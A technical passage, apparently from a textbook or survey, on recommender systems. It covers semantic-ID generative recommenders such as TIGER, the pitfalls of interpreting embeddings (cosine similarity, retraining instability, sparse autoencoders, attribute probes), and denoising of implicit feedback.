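Computing the probability of every possible code would take too long, so the system uses beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the most probable partial codes at each step. When a partial code is dropped, so is every item whose code begins with it. To measure how often this removes good candidates, Wang and Li (2026), in *Understanding Semantic IDs*, looked at held-out products that a separate recommender had ranked in its top ten. After the third token, TIGER could still reach 35% of these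 office products and 24% of the scientific ones.

In TIGER's original results on beauty products, its NDCG@5 was 29% higher than that of SASRec, a Transformer that scores items directly, but its Recall@10 was practically equal to the best competitor's (0.0648 against 0.0647). Rajput and colleagues took most of the competitors' results from an earlier paper. In Wang and Li's tests on three Amazon datasets, SASRec had a higher NDCG@10 than TIGER on all three. A simple ranker that counts how often products follow or accompany each other in people's histories also had a higher NDCG@10 than TIGER on all three, including 0.102 against 0.095 on office products. As with diffusion models, a comparison without simple baselines would have made TIGER look too good.

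Wang and Li's method uses a separate ranking twice, first to keep promising partial codes in the beam and then to reorder the finished list. It raised TIGER's NDCG@10 by between 8% and 31%. Most of that gain came from reordering. On office products, keeping promising partial codes without reordering raised NDCG@10 only from 0.0949 to 0.0950, while reordering alone raised it to 0.1035.

### Codebook size and depth

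Three codebooks of 256 entries, as in TIGER, allow 16.8 million codes while storing only 768 vectors. A fourth codebook raises the number of codes to 4.3 billion. Larger codebooks describe items more precisely, but each entry is then trained on fewer items. Adding codebooks also increases precision, but *From a Static Multi-Level Small Semantic Codebook to a Dynamic Single-Level Large* (2026) points out that it lengthens the sequence the recommender has to predict.

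Wang and Li found that the first two tokens keep many similar items together, but the third keeps few more together than chance would. The third token mainly distinguishes items within a group. Developers can therefore test whether an extra level is worthwhile by counting how many neighbours still share a code prefix and comparing that with the count when the last token is assigned at random.

In residual quantization, each token encodes what the earlier tokens left over. Product quantization avoids this dependence by splitting the vector into parts and coding each part separately. For the item at (0.9, 0.4), one codebook would encode the 0.9 and another the 0.4. *Where Reasoning Matters* (2026) describes these as the two main families, hierarchical and parallel.

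### Unused entries

Training can end up using only a few entries of a codebook, a failure called codebook collapse. The usual measure is coverage, the share of entries that at least one item uses. Rajput and colleagues started their codebooks from k-means cluster centres to prevent collapse, and trained until coverage was at least 80%. *Preference Discerning with LLM-Enhanced Generative Retrieval* (2024) reports over 95% coverage after changes to the network, with the text vectors standardised beforehand.

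Coverage can be high even when usage is very uneven. If one of 256 entries takes half the items and the others share the rest equally, coverage is 100%, but the perplexity, the number of equally used entries that would give the same variety, is only 32. *S²GR* (2026) describes this imbalance and adds a loss that pushes entries apart.

### Collisions

Two items collide when they get the same code. *Faithful Evaluation of Semantic-ID Tokenizers for Generative Recommendation* (Zhang, Szymanski and colleagues, 2026) defines the collision rate as the share of items that collide with at least one other. With four codebooks of 256 entries each, this rate ranged from 9% to 20% for RQ-VAE and from 16% to 31% for residual k-means.

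A shortage of codes can't explain the collisions. If the 47,593 phone accessories in their largest dataset received codes at random, one would expect only 0.26 colliding pairs. Residual k-means produced collisions for more than 13,000 of these items because many descriptions are nearly alike. On Yelp, where the text consists of business names and categories, both methods gave the same code to a group of 65 businesses. In *TriGen* (2026), by contrast, fewer than 1% of items share a code, since 3,686 items received 3,670 different codes.

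Collisions can distort accuracy scores too. Many papers count a hit when the model outputs the right code, even if several items share that code. Zhang, Szymanski and colleagues give partial credit instead. If three items share the correct code and only two of them fit in the top five, the model scores 2/3. The table shows Hit@10 for scientific products. This equals Recall@10 because each test case has one hidden item. LETTER is an RQ-VAE that also learns from user behaviour. QuaSID, from *Stop Treating Collisions Equally* (2026), separates colliding items according to how harmful the collision is.

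| Method | Collision rate | Hit@10 by code | Hit@10 by item | Hit@10 by item, collisions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual k-means | 30.5% | 0.133 | 0.065 | 0.081 |
| RQ-VAE | 20.4% | 0.115 | 0.067 | 0.080 |
| QuaSID | 5.4% | 0.077 | 0.075 | 0.079 |
| LETTER | 1.2% | 0.080 | 0.077 | 0.079 |

Residual k-means moves from first place to last when the score counts items rather than codes. The last column gives the scores after changing the final token of as few items as possible, using the replacements that add the least error, and retraining the recommender. The four methods are then almost equal on this dataset, and residual k-means comes first on phone accessories and beauty products. Much of the apparent progress in coding methods may therefore have come from how they handle collisions, which a service can fix separately. On Yelp, however, LETTER keeps a clear lead.

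TIGER resolves collisions by adding a fourth token, so two items that share the code (7, 1, 4) get the codes (7, 1, 4, 0) and (7, 1, 4, 1). The added token makes each code unique but does not describe the item.

### Detail that doesn't predict preference

Reconstruction keeps whatever varies most in the description, which may have little to do with what people want. Suppose phone cases are described by two numbers. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the style of the description, and the second is 0.1 or −0.1 depending on which phone the case fits. With a single codebook of two entries, separating the cases by style leaves a squared error of 0.01, while separating them by phone leaves an error of 1. Minimising the error therefore gives codes that record the style and lose the phone, which matters far more to buyers.

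Neither reconstruction error nor coverage can detect this problem. The direct test is to train the same recommender on different codes and compare the rankings. Zhang, Szymanski and colleagues ran this test after adding to the text vectors information about which items occur close together in users' histories. With residual k-means and no collisions, Hit@10 rose on all four datasets, by 2% to 63%. The largest gain was on Yelp, from 0.035 to 0.057, where the text gives the least information about each business. PLUM also added a training task based on co-occurrence, which greatly improved both recall and the share of videos with a unique code. Its evaluation scored collisions fairly by picking one of the matching videos at random.

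Codes also lose detail that the text vectors contained. Wang and Li compared each item's ten nearest neighbours before and after coding and found that, on average, only 32% of the original neighbours remained. Other nearby items had mostly replaced the missing ones, so the codes kept the broad organisation. However, this test measures how closely the codes match the text, and a code that left out irrelevant wording might score badly but still lead to good recommendations.

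### Rearranging a description

Whether a small change alters a code depends on where the item lies. The two items at (0.9, 0.4) and (0.95, 0.45) are 0.07 apart and share a code. Items at (0.52, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.52) are only 0.04 apart, but they are on opposite sides of the boundary between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their first tokens differ. Their residuals also differ, so their later tokens can differ too.

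Wang and Li tested this by reordering the fields of product descriptions without changing any words, for example by moving the title ahead of the description. The text vectors barely changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.994 to the originals, and about 99% were still closest to the original vector for the same product. Even so, an average of 38% of the items got a different code. The table gives averages over three datasets for some of the eight methods.

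| Method | Items with a changed code | Original neighbours kept after coding |
|---|---|---|
| RQ-VAE | 51% | 22% |
| Residual k-means on RQ-VAE's encoded vectors | 52% | 27% |
| Residual k-means on text vectors | 22% | 37% |
| Product quantization | 25% | 24% |

Residual k-means is about as unstable as RQ-VAE when it runs on the vectors from RQ-VAE's encoder, but much more stable when it runs on the original text vectors. Most of the instability therefore seems to come from the learned encoder rather than the quantization.

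A changed code matters when a service recomputes codes without retraining the recommender. TIGER kept 18% of items recoded this way in the beam after the first token and almost none after the third. Freezing each item's code avoids the problem, but then genuine corrections to its description have no effect either. Wang and Li only rearranged text, so the effect of rewording and how easily a seller could exploit it are still unknown. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a separate threat, fake user histories.

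### New items

A new item can get a code as soon as it has a description, because the trained encoder and codebooks also work on new text. The recommender may already have learned the item's tokens from similar items. Rajput and colleagues tested this by removing 5% of the test items from the training data for beauty products. TIGER found these items more often than a nearest-neighbour search on the text vectors, provided that unseen items were allowed to fill at least 10% of the list. The test favoured TIGER because the system added every unseen item that shared its first three tokens with a predicted code. Without this rule, the model would also have to predict the meaningless fourth token. *Purely Semantic Indexing for LLM-based Generative Recommendation and Retrieval* (2025) reports better results for unseen items with codes that have no such token.

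Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?*, used a more realistic test. They trained on all data from before a cutoff date and tested on later data, so the new items were genuinely new. They also tried a variant that keeps TIGER's representation of the user but scores candidate items directly instead of generating a code. The table shows how often the top 20 contained at least one correct item.

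| Dataset | New items among test targets | TIGER, known items | TIGER, new items | Scoring variant, known items | Scoring variant, new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 95% | 1.3% | 0.02% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Sports | 95% | 1.4% | 0.02% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| WeiboDaily | 25% | 75.9% | 0.3% | 32.6% | 0.8% |
| WeiboTech | 39% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 2.9% |

TIGER almost never retrieved new items, even when all their tokens had appeared in training. On the sports data, 40% of new items had codes that used only tokens from training, but their Recall@20 was only 0.00006. Recall@20 was 0.010 for new items that shared their first three tokens with a training item, but these made up only 0.2% of new items. On WeiboDaily, Peng and colleagues also gave TIGER the first two tokens of the correct code. It then completed the code correctly for 75% of known items and 1.5% of new ones. TIGER has mostly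 learned which complete codes exist, so it can't freely combine familiar tokens into new codes.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* after re-running eight generative recommenders on data for toys, short videos and games. Performance often fell sharply for new items, and larger models helped only slightly. Using an item's text as its identifier improved results several-fold for new items but made them noticeably worse for known ones. Codes from a form of product quantization did better on new items without losing accuracy on known ones. Peng and colleagues also got somewhat better results for new items with codes that depended less on order, although hit rates stayed at about 1% or lower.

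Shared codes have a better record as inputs to models that score items. According to *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), Google, Kuaishou and Meta have used them this way in deployed ranking systems, with better results for new items. A scoring model is given the new item's code and only has to score it, whereas a generative model has to produce every token of the code correctly. A service that constantly adds items should therefore not rely on generation alone to recommend them, and should report accuracy on new items separately, using data split by date.

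## Inspecting the learned features

Services use embeddings for more than ranking. They compare item embeddings to fill a "similar items" row, group users by their embeddings, and feed both kinds of embedding into other models. But training only optimizes the scores, and many different sets of embeddings produce the same scores.

### Cosine similarity

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which is their dot product after scaling each to length 1:

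$$\cos(q_i, q_j) = \frac{q_i \cdot q_j}{\lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert q_j\rVert}$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Suppose we multiply the first coordinate of every item by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 10 to match.

| First item coordinate | Items | User | Scores | Cosine of the items |
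|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| Multiplied by 10 | (10, 1) and (10, −1) | (0.2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0.98 |
| Divided by 10 | (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) | (20, 1) | 3 and 1 | −0.98 |

The three models make identical predictions, but the items look unrelated in one, nearly the same in another and opposite in the third.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that the penalty used in training determines whether this freedom exists. They studied a linear model in which the rows of $XA$ are the user embeddings and the rows of $B$ are the item embeddings, with two common penalties:

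$$\lVert X - XAB^\top\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\lVert AB^\top\rVert_F^2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \lVert X - XAB^\top\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\big(\lVert XA\rVert_F^2 + \lVert B\rVert_F^2\big)$$

The penalty on the left, the kind that input dropout induces, depends only on the product $AB^\top$. Multiplying a column of $A$ by some number and dividing the corresponding column of $B$ by the same number leaves this product unchanged. The rescaled solutions are therefore equally good but can give different cosines, which makes the cosines arbitrary.

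The penalty on the right, which is standard in matrix factorization, fixes the scale. In the example, the first coordinate adds 2² + 1² + 1² = 6 to the penalty in the top row, about 200 in the middle row and about 400 in the bottom row. In general, the penalty is smallest when the users' and the items' squared coordinates have equal totals in each dimension. Training can still rotate all the embeddings together, which doesn't change the angles between them.

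The freedom to rescale embeddings is greatest when they have as many dimensions as there are items. In that case, Steck and colleagues found that one permitted scaling makes the cosine between any two different items 0. Another gives users exactly the same cosines as their raw histories, so the model adds nothing to comparisons between users. In a simulation with 20,000 users, 1,000 items in five known clusters and 50-dimensional embeddings, three reasonable scalings produced visibly different patterns of item similarity.

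The right-hand penalty gives unique cosines, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether they match what people mean by similarity. They suggest comparing predictions instead of embeddings as one remedy. If a second user in the example is at (1, 0), both items score 1 for that user. The items' columns of scores are then (3, 1) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.89 under all three scalings.

### Normalising during training

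Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that cosine similarity is sound if training keeps every item vector at length 1. This rules out most rescalings because they would change the lengths. Bouhsine accepts the result for recommenders trained on plain dot products, and agrees that normalising their vectors afterwards doesn't help.

The proof has a gap, because changes in different coordinates can cancel out. For example, items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length 1 and a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.38 and the second by 0.32 leaves both lengths at 1 but raises the cosine to 0.90. A third item at (1, 0) would rule out this rescaling, since its length would become 1.38. A catalogue with far more items than dimensions will almost always contain enough varied items to rule out every such rescaling, so the conclusion should hold in practice.

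The reply contains no experiments, so it doesn't show whether the resulting angles match any human sense of similarity. Contrastive training, for example, normalises its vectors but also pushes apart users with matching tastes. The reply also doesn't help a service with an existing dot-product model unless the service retrains it. Steck and colleagues had already proposed training on cosine similarity, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

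### Similar items with dissimilar embeddings

Cosine similarity can also mislead when a model has two vectors for each item. In a linear autoencoder with a bottleneck, item $i$ has an encoder vector $U_i$ and a decoder vector $V_i$, and the weight from item $i$ to item $j$ is $U_i \cdot V_j$. Steck showed in 2020 that with full emphasis, which counts only errors on dropped entries, and a wide enough bottleneck, each item's weight on itself is close to zero. Its encoder and decoder vectors are therefore nearly at right angles.

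Suppose the heist film is a good predictor of the western. Then $U_{\text{heist}} \cdot V_{\text{western}}$ is large, while $U_{\text{western}} \cdot V_{\text{western}}$ is close to zero. The two films therefore can't have the same encoder vector, however much their audiences overlap. These vectors reproduce the earlier weights of 0 from each film to itself and 0.30 to the other:

| | Encoder vector | Decoder vector |
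|---|---|---|
| Heist film | (0.3, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Western | (0, 0.3) | (1, 0) |

Yet the two encoder vectors have a cosine of 0, and so do the two decoder vectors.

Steck checked this on the Netflix data with a bottleneck of 1,000 dimensions. For each item, he took the ten items with the largest weights in the most accurate full-rank model and computed the cosines between their encoder vectors. With the near-orthogonality constraint, the vectors in many of these groups were nearly at right angles to each other, while the cosines were considerably higher without it. The exact angles also depend on how the fitting procedure scales the dimensions.

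Full emphasis also improves accuracy at this size, so a "similar items" row that compares encoder vectors could get worse while the recommendations improve. The weights $U_i \cdot V_j$ are a safer basis for that row because they directly measure how strongly one item predicts another.

### Changes between training runs

Training usually starts from random embeddings, and some of that randomness can remain in the trained embeddings. Gabbolini, D'Amico and colleagues (2021), in *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems*, trained three kinds of matrix factorization ten times each on five datasets, changing only the starting values. For every item and user, they compared the ten nearest neighbours in the first run with those in each later run. This method avoids counting a harmless rotation of the embeddings as a change.

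Their measure is the Jaccard index, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. The table shows it for matrix factorization with BPR, the most stable of the three on most measures.

| Dataset | Item neighbours | User neighbours | Top ten recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last.fm (artists) | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| MovieLens-1M (films) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
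| CiteULike (papers) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| BookCrossing (books) | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Pinterest (images) | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Two lists of ten with an index of 0.5 share almost seven items, so Gabbolini and colleagues overstate the problem when they take an index below 0.5 to mean that more than half the recommendations change. Even so, 0.28 on BookCrossing means sharing only four or five items, and another method scored 0.05 there, about one shared book in ten. The test kept the order of the training examples constant. Ordinary retraining often changes that order too, and may well be less stable.

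Popular items kept their neighbours after retraining much better than obscure ones did. An obscure item takes part in few training steps, so its final position still reflects where it started. A service that explains a recommendation by pointing to nearby items may therefore give a different explanation after each retraining, most often for the items with the least data.

Gabbolini and colleagues reduced the instability by adding to each embedding a weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors. With BPR, the index for item neighbours rose from 0.70 to 0.93 on MovieLens-1M and from 0.45 to 0.66 on Pinterest. Some of this gain is automatic, because the neighbours and weights are taken from the interaction matrix and are the same in every run. Accuracy on less popular items stayed level or improved in almost 90% of the measurements.

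### Popularity in the embeddings

Popularity can dominate an embedding even when viewers' choices reveal no tastes. For example, of 1,000 people, 900 might watch one film, 400 a second and 100 a third, with each choice unrelated to the others. The leading direction of the interaction matrix is the single pattern that accounts for the largest share of its squared values. In this example, it weights the films in the ratio 1 : 0.52 : 0.11, which mostly reflects how many people watched each. Matrix factorization with one number per film would reproduce this pattern, and the length of each embedding would indicate the film's popularity.

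Cosine similarity ignores vector length, but popularity still affects the angles between vectors. Suppose the first coordinate records popularity and the second records taste, positive for romance and negative for horror.

- A popular romance at (3, 0.5) and a popular horror film at (3, −0.5) have a cosine of 0.95.
- An obscure romance at (0.5, 0.5) and an obscure horror film at (0.5, −0.5) have a cosine of 0.

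The tastes differ by the same amount in both pairs, but the popular films look almost identical. Subtracting each item's average from the data before training reduces this effect somewhat, although Steck and colleagues consider the benefit limited. A simple check is to correlate each item vector's length and its coordinates along the leading directions with the logarithm of the item's interaction count.

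### Sparse autoencoders

A single coordinate seldom has a clear meaning, partly because rotating the whole set of embeddings changes every coordinate and no score. A sparse autoencoder looks for more meaningful directions. It takes a finished embedding $e$ as input, expands it into a longer list of features $f$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the embedding from those features:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, e + b), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f, \qquad \text{minimising } \lVert e - \hat{e}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

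ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction for one feature, and has length 1 so that training can't lower the penalty by shrinking the features and lengthening the columns. The feature layer is often several times wider than the embedding, and the penalty on $f$ limits how much of the layer is active at once.

Suppose a shop's embeddings have two dimensions, and the direction (1, 0) represents gardening, (0.6, 0.8) baby products and (−0.6, 0.8) dogs. A customer at (0.88, 0.24) could be 0.7 gardening plus 0.3 baby products, or 1.06 gardening plus 0.3 dogs. The amounts add up to 1.00 in the first case and 1.36 in the second, so the penalty favours baby products. The embedding doesn't show whether this choice is correct, and real embeddings don't come with a list of directions.

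Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, tested a sparse autoencoder on synthetic customers whose interests they knew. They defined 75 interests, gave each of 100,000 customers between two and six, and had a language model write matching purchase histories. The sparse autoencoder recovered the directions of 73 interests (97%) from the embeddings of a Transformer recommender trained on these histories. Two older methods, independent component analysis and k-means clustering, recovered 59% and 52%.

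The autoencoder was less successful at measuring how much of each interest a customer had. Its estimated mixtures had an average cosine similarity of 0.58 with the true ones, while the best possible linear method would have reached 0.78. It also tended to split one interest among several features, so a feature named "gardening" may cover only some of the customers interested in gardening. In a related test on averaged product vectors, a typical feature had a correlation of about 0.35 with its best-matching interest. This rose to about 0.70 after Kozaczuk and colleagues merged features that pointed in similar directions.

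These synthetic customers were designed to fit the method's assumptions, and results on language models are less encouraging. Kozaczuk and colleagues cite earlier work in which sparse autoencoders with frozen random directions matched fully trained ones. In their own synthetic tests, a similar baseline performed comparably only when the embeddings had few dimensions, and they did not run it on real data.

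### Features found in real recommenders

*Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (Arviv, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) applied a sparse autoencoder with 22 features to 20-dimensional film embeddings. A language model proposed a name for each feature based on the films that activated it most strongly. For matrix factorization on MovieLens-1M, the table shows how many of those films are catalogued under the matching genre or period.

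| Feature | Top 10 films | Top 50 films |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 100% | 100% |
| Horror | 100% | 100% |
| 1990s action | 100% | 94% |
| Romance | 100% | 74% |
| Action | 90% | 60% |
| Crime | 80% | 52% |
| Animation | 40% | 48% |

The recommender never received genre labels, so it must have learned genres from who watched what. The percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline, though, because having half of the top films match is impressive only if the genre is rare. They also don't show how many horror films fail to activate the horror feature.

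One feature responded to popularity. The ten films that activated it most strongly were on average in the top 4.4% of the catalogue by popularity, and in the top 1% when the embeddings came from a neural recommender. Kozaczuk and colleagues also found features that tracked how active a user was instead of what they liked, and had to relabel them before searching for audiences.

The features are only useful for explaining a ranking if the embeddings rebuilt from them still produce it. Arviv and colleagues add a term to the loss that compares the recommender's scores before and after reconstruction. Without this term, recommendations from the rebuilt embeddings matched the originals poorly, but giving it too much weight made the features less sparse and harder to interpret. *From Knots to Knobs* (Spišák, Peška and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of accuracy directly. With ELSA, a low-rank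 relative of EASE, 32 active features were enough to keep 95% of the original Recall@20 on MovieLens-25M. Mult-VAE's embeddings were much harder to rebuild without losing accuracy.

Simpler methods sometimes do as well as sparse autoencoders. Kozaczuk and colleagues used text descriptions to search for audiences in MovieLens-1M and found no significant difference in ranking quality between sparse autoencoder features and k-means clusters. The features did give more varied descriptions, however. For viewers of the *Jurassic Park* films, the top five clusters were all variations on comedy, while the top five features covered thrillers, action, comedy, sequels and science fiction.

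Some measures of feature quality depend on the same embeddings that the features were learned from. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026) rated a feature as coherent if the items that activated it most strongly had high cosine similarity in the embeddings that the autoencoder was trained to reconstruct. Items that activate the same feature share a direction in that space, so a fairly high score is almost guaranteed. Product categories or human judgements would provide an independent check.

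### Personal attributes

User embeddings can reveal personal attributes that the service never recorded. The standard test is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from the embedding. Logistic regression is a common choice:

$$\Pr(\text{attribute} \mid p_u) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-w \cdot p_u - c)}$$

The tester fits $w$ and $c$ on some of the users whose attribute is known and measures accuracy on the rest. Rescaling the dimensions doesn't limit what a probe can find, because $w$ can compensate. The probe can also find an attribute that is spread across several dimensions, because it uses a weighted sum of them. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a more flexible classifier might still recover the attribute.

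Kozaczuk and colleagues provide related evidence without training a classifier on the attribute. They built embeddings from the Amazon purchases of 5,027 Americans, some of whom had reported in a survey that they had become parents or moved house. A language model picked the relevant sparse autoencoder features by name and ranked customers by them. The top of the ranking contained 5.3 times as many people with the life event as a random selection would. A randomly chosen person with the event ranked above a randomly chosen person without it 71.5% of the time.

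That leaves much uncertainty about any individual, but the ranking needed no examples of new parents. A classifier trained on labelled examples could plausibly do better. Kozaczuk and colleagues warn that anyone with the embeddings and some example histories could make such inferences with little effort. They also point out that a service can find and remove a named feature. Because one interest may be spread over several features, the service should rerun the probe afterwards.

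### Changing a feature

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the recommender uses it. To test that, one can change a feature, rebuild the embedding and see how the ranking moves. In matrix factorization, raising a feature of an item by $\delta$ changes user $u$'s score for that item by

$$\delta\,(p_u \cdot d_j)$$

where $d_j$ is the feature's direction. Some users' rankings will therefore change for almost any feature and a large enough $\delta$, whatever its name. The informative part is whether the change affects the users and items that the name implies and leaves the rest alone.

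Arviv and colleagues raised a genre-aligned feature in Bob Dylan's embedding until he appeared in the top 30 for people who mainly listened to metal, contemporary pop or electronic music. This shows that edits can promote an item to a chosen audience. A comparison with an equally large change to a random feature would show how much the genre label matters. Alfasi and colleagues offer some evidence that edits can have specific effects. When they changed features associated with women's fashion, the balance between men's and women's products shifted, but the recommendation lists still overlapped heavily with the originals. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) also reports changes that agree with the features' interpretations.

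Spišák and colleagues edited the user's features instead. They scaled the features to add up to 1, reduced them all by a fraction $\alpha$, and gave that share to one chosen feature. For a viewer of classic Hollywood films, an $\alpha$ of 0.15 on the "Children" feature added *Toy Story* to the recommendations, and the same boost to "Love story" added *Casablanca* and *Titanic*.

They then tried this across many users, steering each towards the tag that stood out most in that user's hidden films. With ELSA, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 added more films with the target tag while keeping the lists relevant. This choice of target favours the method, because it steers users towards films they are known to have watched. With Mult-VAE, boosting the feature that best represented each tag failed completely, since many tags shared the same feature. Choosing the feature most unique to each tag helped only partly.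 Yet Mult-VAE had scored best on one measure of how narrowly features and tags correspond, which suggests that a feature may be easy to name but useless for control.

### Checking an embedding before use

1. Find out how training treated the scale of the dimensions. If it neither normalised the vectors nor penalised users and items separately, compare predicted scores or item-to-item weights instead of cosines. Even with a fixed scale, have people judge a sample of the supposed neighbours.
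2. Train the model several times with different starting values and compare the neighbour lists, separately for popular and obscure items. Don't show neighbours as explanations where most of them change.
3. Correlate vector length and the leading directions with interaction counts, and see whether popular items from unrelated genres appear similar.
4. Train probes for sensitive attributes on some users and test them on others. Compare the results with a classifier that sees only how active each user is, and restrict access to the embeddings if the probes do clearly better.
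5. Before relying on a named feature, check that the rebuilt embeddings keep the recommender's accuracy and test the name on items that played no part in choosing it. Then change the feature and compare the effect with that of an equally large change to a random one.

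## Removing mistaken interactions from the training data

An embedding can pass all of these checks and still misrepresent a person, because its training data includes clicks the person regretted. Data cleaning aims to remove these clicks or give them less weight.

### Sources and amount of natural noise

Misclicks, gifts and shared accounts cause only part of natural noise. Misleading headlines attract clicks from people who dislike the article, and items at the top of a page get clicks because of their position. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation* (2026) identifies both causes, and *ANCHOR* adds curiosity and herd behaviour. These errors are concentrated on particular items. If a hundred people are misled by the same headline, they appear to share a taste in the interaction matrix, so a model learns their clicks more easily than a hundred unrelated mistakes.

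A service can estimate the amount of noise if it also records what happened after a click, such as a purchase, a return, a rating or the time spent reading. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) made such estimates for three datasets in *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation*.

| Dataset | Interactions | Counted as mistaken if | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adressa (news clicks) | 419,491 | read for under 10 seconds | 59% |
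| Yelp (restaurants and bars) | 1,672,520 | rated below 3 out of 5 | 16% |
| Amazon-Book (purchases) | 2,714,021 | rated below 3 out of 5 | 7% |

These signals are only proxies for error. Someone who gives a novel two stars meant to buy it, and a reader can get everything they need from a short news item in eight seconds. A click without a purchase is even weaker evidence, since shoppers click on several products to compare them. The estimate also depends on the cutoff. *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias* (Zeng, Lu and Zhang, 2026) counts every MovieLens rating below 5 as mistaken, including 4 out of 5.

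Wang, Feng and colleagues measured the harm by training NeuMF, a neural extension of matrix factorization, with and without the mistaken interactions, and testing both versions only on choices users were satisfied with. In *Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback* (2021), an extended version of the same work, they report that removing the mistakes raised Recall@20 from 0.316 to 0.404 on Adressa (28%) and from 0.0265 to 0.0293 on Amazon-Book (11%). These gains roughly indicate what a perfect cleaning method could achieve.

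### Adaptive denoising training

Many services have no rating or reading time for most interactions. Wang, Feng and colleagues proposed adaptive denoising training, which needs neither. The method relies on the order in which a model learns. Early in training, NeuMF had clearly higher losses on mistaken clicks than on genuine ones. By the end, it had memorised both kinds and the losses were about equal. The researchers suggest that disliked items resemble the items a person never chose, which makes a label of 1 harder to fit for them.

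Write $\hat{y}_{ui}$ for the model's predicted probability that user $u$ interacts with item $i$. The loss on a recorded 1 is $\ell_{ui} = -\log \hat{y}_{ui}$. The truncated loss ignores recorded 1s whose loss exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-CE}}(u,i) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x_{ui}=1 \text{ and } \ell_{ui} > \tau(T) \\ \ell_{ui} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \epsilon(T) = \min(\alpha T,\ \epsilon_{\max})$$

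At each training step $T$, the method chooses $\tau$ to drop a share $\epsilon(T)$ of the examples. The share starts at zero, because an untrained model can't yet distinguish the two kinds, and rises steadily to a maximum, $\epsilon_{\max}$. In the published algorithm, $\epsilon$ is a share of the whole training batch, half of which consists of sampled 0s, so an $\epsilon_{\max}$ of 0.2 can remove 40% of the recorded interactions.

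The reweighted loss keeps every interaction but discounts the ones that fit badly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-CE}}(u,i) = \hat{y}_{ui}^{\,\beta}\;\ell_{ui} \quad \text{for } x_{ui}=1$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the ordinary loss, and a larger $\beta$ discounts more heavily. Examples labeled 0 are weighted by $(1-\hat{y}_{ui})^\beta$, which keeps them from dominating training. The best results came with $\beta$ between 0.15 and 0.3.

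Suppose a viewer called Emma has watched five programmes, and the model is at an early stage of training.

| Programme | What happened | Prediction | Loss | Weight at $\beta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime drama | Enjoyed it | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| Spy thriller | Enjoyed it | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Courtroom series | Enjoyed it | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Dating show | Misclick, closed at once | 0.12 | 2.12 | 0.65 |
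| Beekeeping documentary | Loved it, as few others did | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.63 |

With the truncated loss, dropping one of the five interactions removes the beekeeping documentary, and dropping two also removes the misclick, so no threshold removes only the misclick. The reweighted loss gives the two programmes almost the same weight.

A better rule based on the loss would not solve this. Suppose Emma actually loves the dating show and opened the documentary by accident. The interaction matrix would be the same, and so would every loss calculated from it. Zeng and colleagues likewise point out that the record alone cannot determine the probability that a recorded 1 is genuine, which is why cleaning methods have to rely on assumptions.

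The example also shows why discounting has only a mild effect. If a sigmoid produces the predictions, each 1 pushes its own score up in proportion to $(1-\hat{y})\,\hat{y}^{\beta}$. The misclick's push is about nine times as strong as the crime drama's without the discount, and still about six times as strong with $\beta = 0.2$.

### Results on cleaned test sets

Wang, Feng and colleagues removed mistaken interactions from the test set but left them in the training and validation data. This design tests whether a model trained on noisy data can recommend things people end up liking. Later work, such as *Double Correction Framework for Denoising Recommendation* (2024), uses the same design. The table gives the results from the extended version, as Recall@20 for Adressa and Recall@50 for the other datasets. GMF is a form of matrix factorization with a learned weight for each dimension.

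| Dataset | Model | Ordinary loss | Truncated | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adressa | GMF | 0.2141 | 0.2170 | 0.2142 |
| | NeuMF | 0.3159 | 0.3106 | 0.3185 |
| | CDAE | 0.3208 | 0.3220 | 0.3164 |
| Amazon-Book | GMF | 0.0609 | 0.0707 | 0.0682 |
| | NeuMF | 0.0512 | 0.0725 | 0.0628 |
| | CDAE | 0.0989 | 0.1088 | 0.1022 |
| Yelp | GMF | 0.0840 | 0.0871 | 0.0861 |
| | NeuMF | 0.0750 | 0.0825 | 0.0788 |
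| | CDAE | 0.1112 | 0.1165 | 0.1161 |

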